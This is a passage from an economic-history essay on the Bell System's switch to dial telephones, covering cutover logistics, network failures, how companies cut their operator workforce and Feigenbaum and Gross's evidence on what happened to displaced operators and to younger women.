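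Downstairs, men stood along the frame where the subscribers' lines entered the building. Each line passed through a heat coil, a small, easily removed protective device, and the men had threaded cords behind the rows of coils. On the dispatcher's order they pulled the cords, and within thirty seconds every subscriber was disconnected from the old exchange. The men wore goggles or visors because the coils flew out. In the cutover that Van Hagan describes, another group then cut certain cables with small axes, each man at a post marked with his name.

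Small insulating wedges, also hung on cords, had kept the new exchange's automatic equipment from responding to calls on the old one. Men pulled the wedges out at midnight, and the switches began to move as people dialed. In Lewiston and Auburn, more than a hundred employees took part in the changeover, and the mayor of one city made the first call to the mayor of the other.

After workers used the axes, the company had no quick way to return to the old switchboard. The staff disconnected its batteries and locked the building the same night. Bell relied almost entirely on earlier tests to prevent failures, and expected to find any remaining faults on Sunday and Monday. Van Hagan reports no failures, but the account appeared in a company magazine, which had little reason to print them. Feigenbaum and Gross's records of 688 converted cities give the date, place and number of subscribers affected,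 but do not measure how well new exchanges worked in their first weeks.

### Dial and manual exchanges side by side

A partly converted city needed special equipment, sometimes for decades, to connect calls between its dial and manual exchanges. The Bureau of Standards guide describes the equipment for calls in both directions.

A caller with a dial telephone on a panel exchange dialed a number in a manual exchange as usual. The panel exchange's sender stored the digits and found a free trunk, and a lamp lit in front of a "B" operator at the manual exchange. A display called a call indicator showed her the number in lighted digits. She tested the line and plugged the trunk into its jack without speaking to anyone. Some exchanges had no call indicator, so the "B" operator asked the caller for the number.

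For a call from a manual exchange to a dial exchange, the caller gave the number to an "A" operator as before. She passed it to an operator at the dial exchange, who had a keyboard instead of cords and keyed in the number for the machine to connect. If the "A" operator had a dial at her own position, she could dial the number herself, without the second operator.

This arrangement limited what Bell could save while a city was only partly converted. Take a large city in which every call runs between two exchanges and a share d of the telephones is on dial. If calls go between telephones at random, a call from one dial telephone to another needs no operator, a call from dial to manual needs one, and a call that starts at a manual telephone needs two. The average number of operators per call is then (1 − d)(2 + d):

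| Share of telephones on dial | Operators per call | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | none |
| 25% | 1.69 | 16% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 38% |
| 75% | 0.69 | 66% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The first exchanges converted in a city saved less than a proportional share of the total savings and the last ones saved more, so a company that had started converting a city had a growing reason to finish. This calculation leaves out calls that still needed an operator's help.

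Many calls still needed an operator after an exchange switched to dial. Van Hagan notes that the operators in a new dial exchange handled calls to nearby towns, helped people who could not get through, and took calls to numbers that had changed or no longer existed. Callers also needed operators for long-distance calls, information about numbers and emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross found that these jobs went to older and more experienced women, since the machine had taken the simpler calls.

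The operators who remained increasingly used the automatic equipment to connect calls. Robb, Millard and McPhee's *Dial Switching of Connecticut Toll Calls* describes a system in which an operator in one exchange dialed a subscriber in another directly if that exchange was automatic, and went through a local operator if it was not. Companies built such networks in Southern California, Connecticut and Ohio during the 1920s and 1930s, according to *Automatic Switching for Nationwide Telephone Service* (1952). In Nashua in 1954, experienced operators trained newer colleagues in this kind of long-distance dialing before the cutover.

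Emergency calls were harder to convert, because callers were used to telling the operator what was wrong and leaving the rest to her. When Milford, New Hampshire, switched to dial in 1962, the company asked everyone to memorize one number for the fire department and another for the police, according to Milford History Online. After Norwood and Canton, near Boston, switched in 1961, the telephone company kept an operator in the old buildings to catch misdialed calls. The company planned to move this service to Boston once people made fewer mistakes, according to Norwood Historical Society's *Norwood and Canton Last Towns In Area To ‘Cut Over’*. Callers in both towns could still dial 0 for an operator.

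### One city at a time, or one exchange at a time

Cities with fewer than 100,000 people usually switched to dial all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross tested this with AT&T's figures for larger towns. Among cities of 50,000 to 100,000 people that had begun to convert, nearly all had every telephone on dial by 1940, whether they had begun in 1922 or 1938. Among cities of 200,000 to 500,000, those that had started earlier were further along. Nearly all cities above 500,000 had started before 1925, yet many were still unfinished in 1940. New York had hundreds of exchanges and converted them neighborhood by neighborhood.

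Massachusetts shows both patterns. Lawrence, Worcester and Lowell were separate industrial cities, each with its own date. The towns around Boston belonged to a single urban area, but the last of them changed 38 years after the first:

| Place | Change to dial |
|---|---|
| Brookline (one exchange, about 1,800 customers) | July 1923 |
| Lawrence | December 1924 |
| Worcester | June 1930 |
| Lowell | March 1939 |
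| Arlington | May 1955 |
| Norwood and Canton | 1961 |

A mistake in one of these conversions could disrupt service in one town or neighborhood, and engineers could correct it before the next cutover, which might be months or years away. The equipment also differed from place to place. By the 1950s, a call across greater Boston might pass through a manual switchboard, a panel exchange, or a newer crossbar exchange like Arlington's. A design fault in one type could not have stopped the others.

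### Local and correlated failure

The worst breakdown of Bell's automatic service came in New York City in 1969 and 1970, when many subscribers waited a long time for a dial tone and others dialed a number and heard nothing. Midtown Manhattan was among the areas hit hardest. Service broke down because New York Telephone, the local Bell company, had underestimated how fast calling would grow, installed too little equipment, and trained too few people to maintain it. Other Bell companies had to send workers to help.

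When an automatic exchange is overloaded, callers tend to add to the load. The exchange has a limited number of devices to receive digits, and a caller who finds them all busy gets no dial tone. Many people then hang up and try again, or start dialing too soon and reach a wrong number, and every attempt takes up equipment. Manual exchanges also slowed down under overload, but an operator could at least tell the caller what was happening.

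The exchanges in New York broke down together because the same company had made the forecast for all of them. The failure did not spread to Chicago, where another company had made its own forecast. It also developed over months, which gave engineers time to see where new equipment would help most.

On the afternoon of January 15, 1990, AT&T's long-distance network, the largest in the country, failed. In December 1989, AT&T had loaded the same new program into all 114 of the network's large computer-controlled switches. The program worked for about a month. Then a switch in New York developed a minor fault, took itself out of service for a few seconds to reset, and signaled neighboring switches to stop sending it calls. When it recovered, it began sending them calls again.

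The new program had an error in the code that handled this recovery. If two messages from the recovering switch reached a neighbor within about a hundredth of a second, the second could overwrite data the neighbor needed. The neighbor detected the damage and reset itself. Its backup processor ran the same program and could fail in the same way. When the neighbor recovered, it sent its own burst of messages and set off the same fault in other switches. For about nine hours, roughly half of the long-distance calls attempted on AT&T's network failed. Engineers stopped the cycle by reducing the flow of messages between the switches.

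The backup processor protected each switch against a broken part but not against a software error, because both processors ran the same software. Local calls continued because the regional companies ran their own switches, and customers who knew the right code could place long-distance calls through AT&T's competitors.

Bell's original test for the dial would not have caught this kind of risk. Networks with the same average reliability can fail in very different ways. If 100 exchanges are each out of service on one day in 1,000 and fail independently, at least one is down on about one day in ten, but three or more are down together only about once in 18 years. If all 100 share a fault that strikes on one day in 1,000, the whole network stops every few years. Each subscriber loses the same amount of service in both cases, but the shared fault is far more dangerous for a city that needs to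 call an ambulance. Businesses that all depend on one AI model face the same risk of failing together.

When exchanges share a design, manufacturers can make identical switches more cheaply and staff can move between them. AT&T could also repair one program and install the repair everywhere. A mixed network, by contrast, needs call indicators, keyboard operators and people who understand several generations of machinery.

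A slower installation would not have been enough by itself either. The faulty program had already run for a month without trouble, because the error appeared only when messages arrived in quick succession. More weeks of testing might have missed it too. The damage would have been smaller if some switches had still been running the old program on January 15. Because the conversion to dial took almost sixty years, Bell's exchanges had been a mix of old and new equipment for all that time, although nobody had slowed the conversion for that purpose.

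## How telephone companies reduced their operating force

A fully converted exchange needed only about a third as many operators as a manual exchange handling the same calls. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, so telephone companies had time to plan, and they made much of the reduction before the machines started. They stopped hiring permanent operators, filled vacancies with temporary ones, and relied on women leaving voluntarily. After the conversion, they transferred some operators to other exchanges or duties and tried to find outside jobs for some of the rest.

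The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics described these methods in a February 1932 study of the dial telephone and unemployment. It reported figures for 20 unnamed exchanges and companies and for the Bell operating companies as a whole.

### Hiring stops and temporary operators

A company could not let its staff shrink before a cutover, because subscribers kept calling through the old switchboard until then. The Bureau found that exchanges needed more operators than usual during the preparations. Companies generally hired the extra women as temporary staff. Their jobs ended with the manual switchboard, so the company could let them go without breaking any promise to its regular staff.

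The Bureau's figures for one exchange, which changed to dial in 1927, follow this pattern:

| Year | Dial telephones | Experienced operators | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0 | 214 | 74 |
| 1926 | 0 | 244 | 35 |
| 1927 | 20,880 | 186 | 1 |
| 1928 | 22,173 | 157 | 0 |
| 1929 | 22,945 | 123 | 6 |
| 1930 | 22,450 | 120 | 4 |

In 1925 a quarter of the operators were trainees. A year later the exchange had half as many trainees but 30 additional experienced women, and in the year of the cutover it had a single trainee. The total force fell from 279 to 187 that year, a drop of 33 percent. Since up to 40 percent of operators normally left in a year, the exchange could have lost this many without dismissing any, though we can't tell from yearly totals whether it dismissed any. The force took three more years to fall to 124. Either subscribers needed a lot of help at first, or the company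 was waiting for women to leave.

Government telephone services also used temporary staff. *The Telephone Girls*, a 1925 newspaper report from Auckland, New Zealand, describes a central exchange with about 150 women and girls, a substantial proportion of them temporary. The exchange was due to switch to automatic operation at midnight that Saturday, and the Post and Telegraph authorities had still not announced whom they would keep. The general feeling was that most of the temporary women would lose their jobs.

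### What resignations could achieve

Suppose that 40 percent of operators leave each year and the company hires no permanent replacements. A force of 100 falls to 60 after one year and 36 after two, and after t years 100 × 0.6^t are left. If the dial exchange will need 30 operators, the company can reach that number in about 2.4 years without dismissing anyone. If it stops hiring only six months before the cutover, it will still have about 77 operators at that point and must dismiss 47.

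This calculation assumes that every operator is equally likely to leave, which is unrealistic. Many young women stayed a few months, while others made a career of the work. Suppose instead that 25 long-serving operators leave at 5 percent a year and the other 75 leave at 52 percent. Average turnover is still 40 percent at the start, but it falls as the short-stay women go:

| Time from hiring stop to cutover | Operators left, all leaving at 40% | Dismissals needed | Operators left, two groups | Long-serving operators among them | Dismissals needed |
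|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 77 | 47 | 76 | 24 | 46 |
| 1 year | 60 | 30 | 60 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 years | 36 | 6 | 40 | 23 | 10 |
| 2.4 years | 30 | 0 | 35 | 22 | 5 |
| 3 years | 22 | 0 | 30 | 21 | 0 |

The two cases hardly differ in the first year. After 2.4 years the company with two groups has about 35 operators, about 22 of them career operators, and needs about seven more months to reach 30. Waiting does little to reduce the number of career operators, because so few resign. The company would want to keep many of them anyway, since long-distance and emergency calls required experience. But if it had to cut below 30, or wanted younger or cheaper staff, it would have to dismiss women who had expected to stay.

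Companies usually spent two to three years preparing, which is about as long as this method takes. The engineers needed that time for buildings, cables and telephones, and nobody seems to have set the schedule to suit the operators.

The calculation covers only permanent staff. If an exchange needs 100 operators until manual service ends but has only 30 permanent ones left, the company must fill the other 70 places with temporary women. Even with perfect planning, those 70 would lose their jobs the night the exchange switched over, and the company could still truthfully report that it had laid off no regular employees.

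Attrition also depends on women having better alternatives. If turnover fell to 15 percent in a slump, 68 of the 100 permanent operators would remain after 2.4 years, and the company would need more than seven years to reach 30. The Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded that the dial directly caused relatively little unemployment before 1929, because of high turnover, transfers and jobs in other industries. It found that the surplus of operators became an acute problem in the Depression, which neither the telephone companies nor other industries had prepared for.

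### Transfers, shorter hours and outside jobs

Transfers worked best in large cities, where a woman could move to a manual exchange across town. The Post Office relied on them in London, where it ran the telephone service. In August 1930 a member of Parliament asked how many telephonists the automatic system had displaced there over the previous year. According to Hansard (1930), the official record of debates, the Postmaster-General replied that the service had discharged none, though it had moved some between exchanges. He did not mention any vacancies that the Post Office had chosen not to fill.

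A smaller city usually converted all at once, so the nearest remaining manual switchboard might be in another town. Companies had preferred to hire young women who lived at home or with close relatives, and few of them could easily move for an operator's wage. Each conversion also left the next exchange with one fewer place to send its surplus staff.

When transfers and resignations were not enough, some companies shortened hours. One of the Bureau's 20 cases, an exchange that converted after the Depression began, went from 591 operators to 310, although a normal dial exchange with its traffic would have employed about 220. The company had kept many of the operators it no longer needed, especially on part-time work. Across the industry in 1930, companies often used part-time work and unpaid leave to keep more people on the payroll.

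In November 1931 an official of one telephone company publicly promised work to every regular employee affected by a coming cutover. The company had previously said only that it hoped to avoid layoffs. The official attributed the change to the community's greater anxiety about jobs and to further study of the problem. The promise did not cover temporary operators, and regular employees might have to accept part-time work.

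There is less evidence on dismissal pay, or severance. The Bureau did not mention it among the telephone companies' measures, although the same issue of its journal listed publications on the subject. Employers who offered dismissal pay usually linked it to length of service. On that basis, dismissing a woman with 15 years at the switchboard would have cost a company much more than dismissing a recent recruit.

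Companies also asked local businesses to hire their former operators. Ethel Best described this in a 1933 report for the federal Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarize. Best surveyed 78 women who had lost their jobs to the dial in two cities and recorded what they were doing a year later:

| Situation a year later | Women |
|---|---|
| Working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities | 18 |
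| Working in shops | 10 |
| Doing clerical work | 8 |
| Operating private switchboards | 7 |
| Working in factories | 4 |
| Working in other jobs, such as waitress, nurse or beautician | 4 |
| Neither rehired nor working elsewhere | 27 |

About two-thirds of the surveyed women who had lost their jobs had work, but many had been unemployed for part of the year and earned less than before. Some of the 27 without work may have married or stopped looking for a job. Only seven of the 33 women who found jobs outside the company were still operating a switchboard, so few could use their training. Two cities are too few to represent the country, and the survey leaves out women who resigned before the cutover or kept their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross later used the census to follow a much larger group of operators over ten years.

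Temporary hiring came closest to a standard policy. Every company could also reduce its workforce by not replacing women who left. The other measures varied by place and year because each operating company managed its own conversions. What happened to an operator therefore depended on whether she held a permanent job, how many manual exchanges remained nearby, and whether her city converted before or after 1929.

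### How many operators the dial replaced

The Bureau of Labor Statistics wanted to know how many jobs the telephone companies no longer had to fill, rather than how many women they dismissed. An exchange with growing traffic might lose few operators and still employ far fewer than it would have needed under manual service. The Bureau therefore asked how many operators each exchange would have employed if their number had grown in step with its calls.

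The exchange in the first table had 288 operators in 1925, including trainees, and 124 in 1930. Calls rose by a fifth over that period, so manual service would have needed about 345 operators by 1930. The Bureau measured the loss from that higher number, which gives 221 jobs, or 64 percent, rather than 164. The loss was close to two-thirds in most fully converted exchanges. It was 93 to 95 percent in three places where another company handled most or all of the long-distance calls, which left the local operators little to do.

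Small rural exchanges also lost a disproportionate number of jobs for their share of telephones. One company had put only 11 percent of its telephones on dial, all in unattended rural exchanges, but needed 16 percent fewer operators. Even a tiny manual exchange required three women to cover the day in eight-hour shifts, and a machine could replace all three.

The Bureau then applied the same method to the Bell operating companies as a whole, taking 1921 as its starting point:

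| | 1921 | 1929 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of telephones on dial | 2.7% | 26.2% | 31.9% |
| Operators employed | 118,470 | 161,669 | 143,979 |
| Calls per operator per month | 10,641 | 13,977 | 15,771 |
| Operators needed at the 1921 rate | 118,470 | 212,361 | 213,400 |
| Difference | 0 | 50,692 | 69,421 |

Bell would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if each had handled only as many calls as in 1921. The dial slowed hiring for most of the decade, but the number of operators still grew by more than 43,000 between 1921 and 1929, so companies had vacancies for women from exchanges converted to dial. In 1930 calls hardly grew, and the number of operators fell by nearly 18,000.

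The dial accounted for only part of the difference. Operators stopped repeating every number back to the caller, which let them handle about 10 percent more ordinary local calls at peak times. A new way of passing calls between exchanges added about 7 percent on those calls. The average time to set up a long-distance call fell from about 12 minutes to 2. The dial's share of telephones rose by about 29 percentage points over the period. By a rough calculation, if converting a telephone to dial saved two-thirds of the operator work it had required, the dial accounts for about 41,500 of the missing jobs and better manual methods for the other 28,000.

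The Bureau considered its estimate conservative because it gave a long-distance call no more weight than a local one and ignored the shorter hours of 1930. But it assumed that people would have made just as many calls without the new equipment. If manual service had become slower or more expensive as cities grew, people would have called less, and the true loss would be smaller than estimated.

New technical jobs replaced few of the lost ones. The number of men installing and maintaining equipment inside Bell's exchanges doubled, from 11,441 to 23,373, but growth in calls alone would have raised it to 20,609. The extra 2,764 jobs, which companies gave to men, equal about 4 percent of the operator jobs lost.

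The number of operators in the whole telephone industry fell from 182,040 in 1930 to 152,700 in 1940, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's census counts, and the remaining force aged quickly. The number of operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, which was 27.8 percent of the 1940 total, while the number of all other operators rose by about 36,000. This pattern would be expected if companies hired few beginners and kept their experienced staff, although the Depression probably also persuaded many women to stay in jobs they would otherwise have left.

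### Black women and the last decades of the job

A company that reduces its staff by not hiring protects the people it already employs. The Bell System employed no Black operators until after 1940, so no Black workers benefited from the transfers, shorter hours or promises of work it offered operators.

The historian Venus Green argues in *Race on the Line* (2001), a history of Bell's operators, that Bell opened the job to Black women only when machines were already taking it over. In cities that had converted, operators no longer handled the simple local calls on which earlier beginners had learned. According to the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW), AT&T's operator force peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, 98 percent of them women. The first Black operators therefore joined during a last period of growth, and those who came later entered a shrinking occupation in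 which white women had decades more experience.

Long-distance calls had kept many operators employed after their exchanges converted to dial. In 1932 the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that machines were beginning to handle the simpler long-distance calls, and warned that dial exchanges would need still fewer operators if this continued. In the 1950s callers began to dial long-distance numbers themselves. Government researchers studied the subject again in the 1960s, in Cherrix's *Women telephone workers and changing technology* (1963), another Women's Bureau report, and in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manpower planning for technological change* (1968), a set of case studies of telephone operators. By then the women at risk included the experienced operators whom companies had kept after the first cutovers.

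## What became of the operators and of younger women

Ten years after the census recorded them at the switchboard, operators whose cities had changed to dial were less likely to have a job than operators elsewhere, and those with jobs were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Women who reached working age after the change seem to have found work at about the usual rate. Feigenbaum and Gross reported both results in 2024 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and used complete census records to study the young women who came after them. Ethel Best's 1933 survey had covered 78 women for one year and had no comparison group.

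### How the study compares cities and women

The study covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually changed to dial in a single night. By April 1940, 261 of them had done so. Feigenbaum and Gross took the dates from AT&T's records and their own newspaper search. The other cities show what happened to young women's work without the change.

Suppose operators fall from 1.5 to 0.6 percent of young women in a city that converts, and rise from 1.5 to 1.6 percent in similar cities that do not. The estimated effect of the cutover is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 1 percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if the converting city would otherwise have followed the same path as the others. Larger cities converted earlier and were changing in other ways, such as keeping more girls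 in high school, so the calculation also allows cities of different sizes to follow different trends.

Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay, an operator in the 1920 census who becomes Daisy Buchanan two years later. A search for her old name in the 1930 census would miss her or find somebody else. They solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. Relatives had often already linked a woman's records from before and after her marriage.

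This produced 16,253 operators traced from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 traced from 1930 to 1940. For about three-quarters of them, the same method also found at least one comparable neighbor. A comparable neighbor lived in the same census district of roughly 1,000 people, had a job, was within five years of the operator's age, and matched her on race, marital status, having children, and whether she and her parents were born in the United States. A local slump would hurt both women, so the study measures the gap between the operators' later outcomes and their neighbors', and whether that gap was larger in cities that converted.

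The method found fewer than one in five operators. Those in cities about to convert were no easier or harder to trace than the rest. The calculations also give extra weight to the kinds of women who were hard to find. But users mostly create pages for their own ancestors, so an operator who never married and had no children was probably less likely to appear, and she may have depended on her job more than most.

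### Serving operators ten years later

In cities that kept manual service, operators were about 25 points more likely than their neighbors to be working for a telephone company as operators ten years later. A cutover during the decade reduced that figure by 8 or 9 points, or about a third. The effects varied with the woman's age at the first census:

| Effect of a cutover, in percentage points | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 | Over 25 |
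|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| In another telephone industry job | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Operator in another industry | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Working at all | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation than before, if still working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

For every 100 operators over 25, a cutover left about 14 fewer working at a telephone company's switchboard. Roughly 7 of the 14 had no job. Two had moved to other telephone work, one ran a switchboard for another employer, and the remaining four or so did something else. Few of the women who lost their places stayed with the company, even at its switchboards elsewhere. Marriage does not account for many of the losses either. Single operators over 25 may have been 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to marry after a cutover, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely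 on.

Younger women lost less because most of them would have left anyway. Among operators aged 16 to 20, the effect on having a job is also less certain, and it shrinks to 2.8 points when the calculation compares each operator only with her matched neighbors. Among those aged 21 to 25, neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

Exchanges lost about two-thirds of their operator jobs when they converted, but only about a third of the women who would otherwise have stayed lost theirs. This is probably because the companies preferred to keep experienced women and hire fewer recruits.

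Operators who were still working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry. To measure the effect on pay, Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the median earnings of the women who held it in 1940. By that measure, operators in unconverted cities later worked in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than their neighbors' did, and a cutover removed more than two-thirds of that advantage. The paper describes the loss as a 5 percent fall in the pay score of operators in converted cities, but the calculation compares them with other women and does not track their scores over time.

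Median earnings don't track individual wages, so a senior operator who started again as a junior typist might have taken a large pay cut that doesn't appear in the data. Months of unemployment between two censuses would not appear either. Older operators also moved away more often after a cutover, though the effect was small and imprecise, and the study does not measure what they lost by moving.

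The averages understate the harm to women who were still operators at the cutover, because the study includes everyone who was an operator at the census, up to ten years earlier. Many of these women had already left by the cutover and lost nothing from it.

### Women who reached working age after the cutover

The number of white, American-born operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city converted, and did not recover. These women had made up nearly all of the beginners, so the cutover closed the usual way into the job. Among all young women in this group, with or without jobs, the changes were:

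| | Average share of young women | Change after a cutover, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 1.15% | −0.66 | 0.05 |
| Working | 40.35% | +0.03 | 0.43 |
| In school | 21.30% | +0.12 | 0.25 |
| Married | 34.92% | +0.08 | 0.30 |
| Had children | 19.85% | +0.22 | 0.21 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate could be off by chance, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell from zero. Only the estimated fall in the number of operators is larger than that. As far as the census data show, young women did not respond to the loss of these jobs by giving up work, staying in school or marrying sooner.

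Young women seem to have gone mainly into offices and restaurants instead. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points, the share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries by 0.52, and the share in beauty parlors by 0.12. Because the shares must add up to 100, a fall in one raises the rest even if nobody finds a new job. That effect would have added only about 0.18 points to secretarial work and 0.06 to restaurant work, so it accounts for only a small part of the growth in restaurants and about a third of the growth in secretarial work.

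The jobs that replaced switchboard work also differed by age. Among women of 21 to 25, secretarial work grew slightly more than restaurant work, and it paid about as well as the switchboard. Those of 16 to 20 could still find jobs after the cutover, but more often in restaurants. Restaurant work grew by 1.20 points in this group and secretarial work by 0.49. The typical pay of the occupations these teenagers entered fell by 1.9 percent, while it hardly fell for the older women.

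### Why employment held up

Employment could have stayed level because wages fell until employers were willing to hire everyone. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of lower wages among young women in converted cities, but their test is weak because the census first collected wage data in 1940. The test relies partly on 72 cities that converted between 1938 and 1940, and it could not have detected a change of up to 10 percent in either direction.

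Young, white, American-born women did not increase their share of the jobs in the occupations that grew, which suggests that the would-be operators were not pushing other women out. But in a 2022 working-paper version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross found that among American-born women who were not white, the share working in restaurants fell by 0.33 percentage points after a cutover, from an average of about 1 percent. The result is only marginally significant, and it is one of a dozen similar comparisons, of which about one would be expected to reach that level by chance. If the drop was real, it was a large loss for women whom the telephone companies refused to hire as operators.

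The dial itself does not seem to have created much work. Young women did not gain other jobs at the telephone companies or at private switchboards. The dial also did not make other businesses much more productive. AT&T estimated that it saved 2.4 seconds a call, or about 1.4 hours a year for each business telephone. Customers did not save money that they could spend elsewhere, because telephone rates usually went up when a city converted. Electricity and cars were also spreading, but the numbers of electricians, auto mechanics and truck drivers did not change with the cutovers.

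Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had similarly predicted that when machines take over some tasks, workers become easier to hire, which gives firms more reason to create new tasks for people. For example, a doctor who could not compete with the telephone company for a capable young woman might now hire one to take notes on patients. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed such workers before, which fits this account.

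The evidence for restaurants is thinner. Restaurant jobs did not spread into new industries in the same way, so waitresses may just have found more of the same work. Help-wanted advertising, the 2022 version's measure of demand, rose by about 20 percent for both typists and waitresses after a cutover, but not for stenographers or secretaries. Secretarial employment may already have been growing faster in cities about to convert, according to the same version, so some of the jobs credited to the cutover could have appeared without it.

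New demand is therefore the most plausible explanation, but the case for it rests partly on ruling out other explanations, and the test that ruled out falling wages was the least precise. Some of the new jobs may also have paid less than the census data could show.

### How much loss the data could hide

The study measured no fall in young women's employment, but it could have missed one. It estimated a gain of 0.03 percentage points with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.81 points to a gain of 0.87. In a city with 10,000 young women, the cutover removed about 66 operator jobs, and the interval for their total employment runs from 81 fewer jobs to 87 more.

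If none of the 66 had found other work, the loss would still fall inside that range. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can exclude a loss as large as the shock itself only "at just above the 10% significance level," short of the usual 5 percent standard. The evidence against a loss half that size is weaker still. The data do make it unlikely that the cutover reduced young women's employment by several times the number of jobs it removed.

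Estimates from two other samples in the 2022 version are similarly uncertain. In 517 cities with continuous newspaper coverage, where the cutover dates should be most complete, the estimated loss is 0.29 points, against a fall in operators of 0.78. That would mean more than a third of the jobs were not replaced, but the standard error is 0.58. Among about 160 large cities, the estimate is a gain of 0.43 points, with a standard error of 1.17.

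The size of the fall in operator jobs is also disputed. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) re-analyzes the data and finds that operator jobs were already growing in cities about to convert. It argues that growing cities hired more operators, and that the original controls, which use each census year's population and number of employed young women, hide this earlier growth. The conclusion that the dial reduced operator jobs still holds, but the original estimates overstate the size and robustness of the effect. If fewer jobs disappeared, it is less surprising that the rest of the local economy could replace them.

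The shock was modest even by the original estimates, because operators made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment. Companies also tended to convert cities whose populations were growing, and the growth continued afterward. Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for the employment growth predicted from each city's mix of industries, and their result did not change. The study does not show how a shrinking city, or one that lost 10 percent of its jobs at once, would have coped.

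The average also conceals large differences between cities. The 2022 version divides them into four equal groups, by manufacturing's share of employment in 1910 and by how far retail sales fell between 1929 and 1933. The change in the share of young women with jobs after a cutover was:

| Group of cities | Grouped by share of manufacturing | Grouped by severity of the Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +2.0 points | +1.5 points |
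| Second quarter | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Third quarter | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Highest quarter | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Factories mostly employed men, which may be why manufacturing cities created fewer new jobs for young women. Where the Depression was worst, employers had little reason to create new jobs for anyone. These explanations are reasonable, but the figures are too large to reflect only what happened to would-be operators. A loss of 2 points is about three times the loss of operator jobs, and a gain of 2 points in cities with little manufacturing is just as hard to attribute to the dial. Some of the difference must come from chance or other changes in those cities. The pattern across the four groups is more believable than any single figure.

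### Whether a different speed would have changed the outcome

The study compares cities that had converted to dial with cities that had not. It does not compare quick conversions with slow ones, because smaller cities all converted in much the same way, with two to three years of preparation and then a switch to dial in one night. Large cities converted one exchange at a time, which might have allowed such a comparison. But the study measures how much of each large city was on dial by 1940, not how quickly it got there, and the employment estimates are very imprecise.

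The study also cannot show what would have happened if the whole country had converted at once. Fewer than one in ten of the smaller cities had changed to dial by 1940, so an operator who lost her job could look for a switchboard in another city, and some did move. The method itself works only because conversion was slow, since it uses cities that had not yet converted as the comparison group. It subtracts anything that happened everywhere, so if conversions in many cities together had weakened demand for young women across the country, the estimates would not include that effect.

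A slower schedule would not necessarily have helped operators over 25, who suffered the largest losses, because few of them would have resigned during a longer wait. If the company had kept hiring in the meantime, more young women would have become career operators before their exchange was automated. The company protected beginners by stopping recruitment in time, which it could do on a fast or slow schedule.

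Delay also changed the economy in which women had to look for new work. Women in the 127 cities that first converted between 1931 and 1940 might have done better if their cities had converted during the 1920s, when offices were hiring. The data only partly support this. Employment fell after cutovers in the places that the Depression hit hardest, but the published results do not differ much between the two decades. Feigenbaum and Gross did not analyze the conversions of 1929 to 1933 separately, because there were too few and those cities differed from the rest in other ways.

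Advance notice of automation may have mattered more than its speed. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) suggest that young women approaching working age could change their plans because newspapers reported cutovers in advance. The share in school did not rise measurably after a cutover, but the census did not record what they studied, so it would not show whether girls took typing courses instead of waiting for openings at the exchange. Every city had a long preparation period, so the study has no comparison group without notice.

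Only models offer a direct comparison of speeds. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) simulates the same efficiency gain arriving at two speeds. A sudden gain immediately cuts the hours that employers hire by 4.6 percent, while a gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of a percent, and they recover after about seven years. This difference depends on the assumption that businesses need time to expand after their costs fall. If they could expand immediately, total hours would not fall at either speed. The telephone data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth, because each smaller city in the study converted only once and at nearly the same pace.

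## What regulators, legislators and unions decided

Managers in Bell's regional companies chose when each exchange changed to dial, and no regulator, legislature or union took that choice away from them. State commissions could have delayed a conversion by refusing the rates that paid for it. They seem to have rarely done so, and in the known decisions they mostly approved conversions or set deadlines for them. Senators objected to dialing their own calls. The operators' unions opposed the dial unsuccessfully in the early 1920s.

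### State commissions

A company that wanted to charge more for dial service had to ask its state commission, which could refuse or attach conditions.

In Davis, California, the city government and three local clubs campaigned to replace the manual exchange with dial service. Pacific Telephone, the Bell company there, agreed to convert if subscribers accepted an increase of up to 25 cents a month. Campaigners canvassed the 401 subscribers whose rates would rise, and 356 signed cards in favor. The California Railroad Commission (1939), which then regulated the state's telephone companies, held a hearing on March 3, approved the rates ten days later and ordered the company to install dial service by December 1.

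Los Banos went the same way a year later. Town groups petitioned for the dial in April 1940, and all but 16 of 391 subscribers accepted the increase, which came to between 10 and 12.5 percent for a household. In July the California Railroad Commission (1940) gave the company until the following March. Pacific Telephone had shown the commissioners these results and forecasts:

| | Davis, manual (1938) | Davis, dial (estimate for 1940) | Los Banos, manual (1939) | Los Banos, dial (estimate for 1941) |
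|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue minus expenses | −$2,549 | $1,775 | −$243 | $3,020 |
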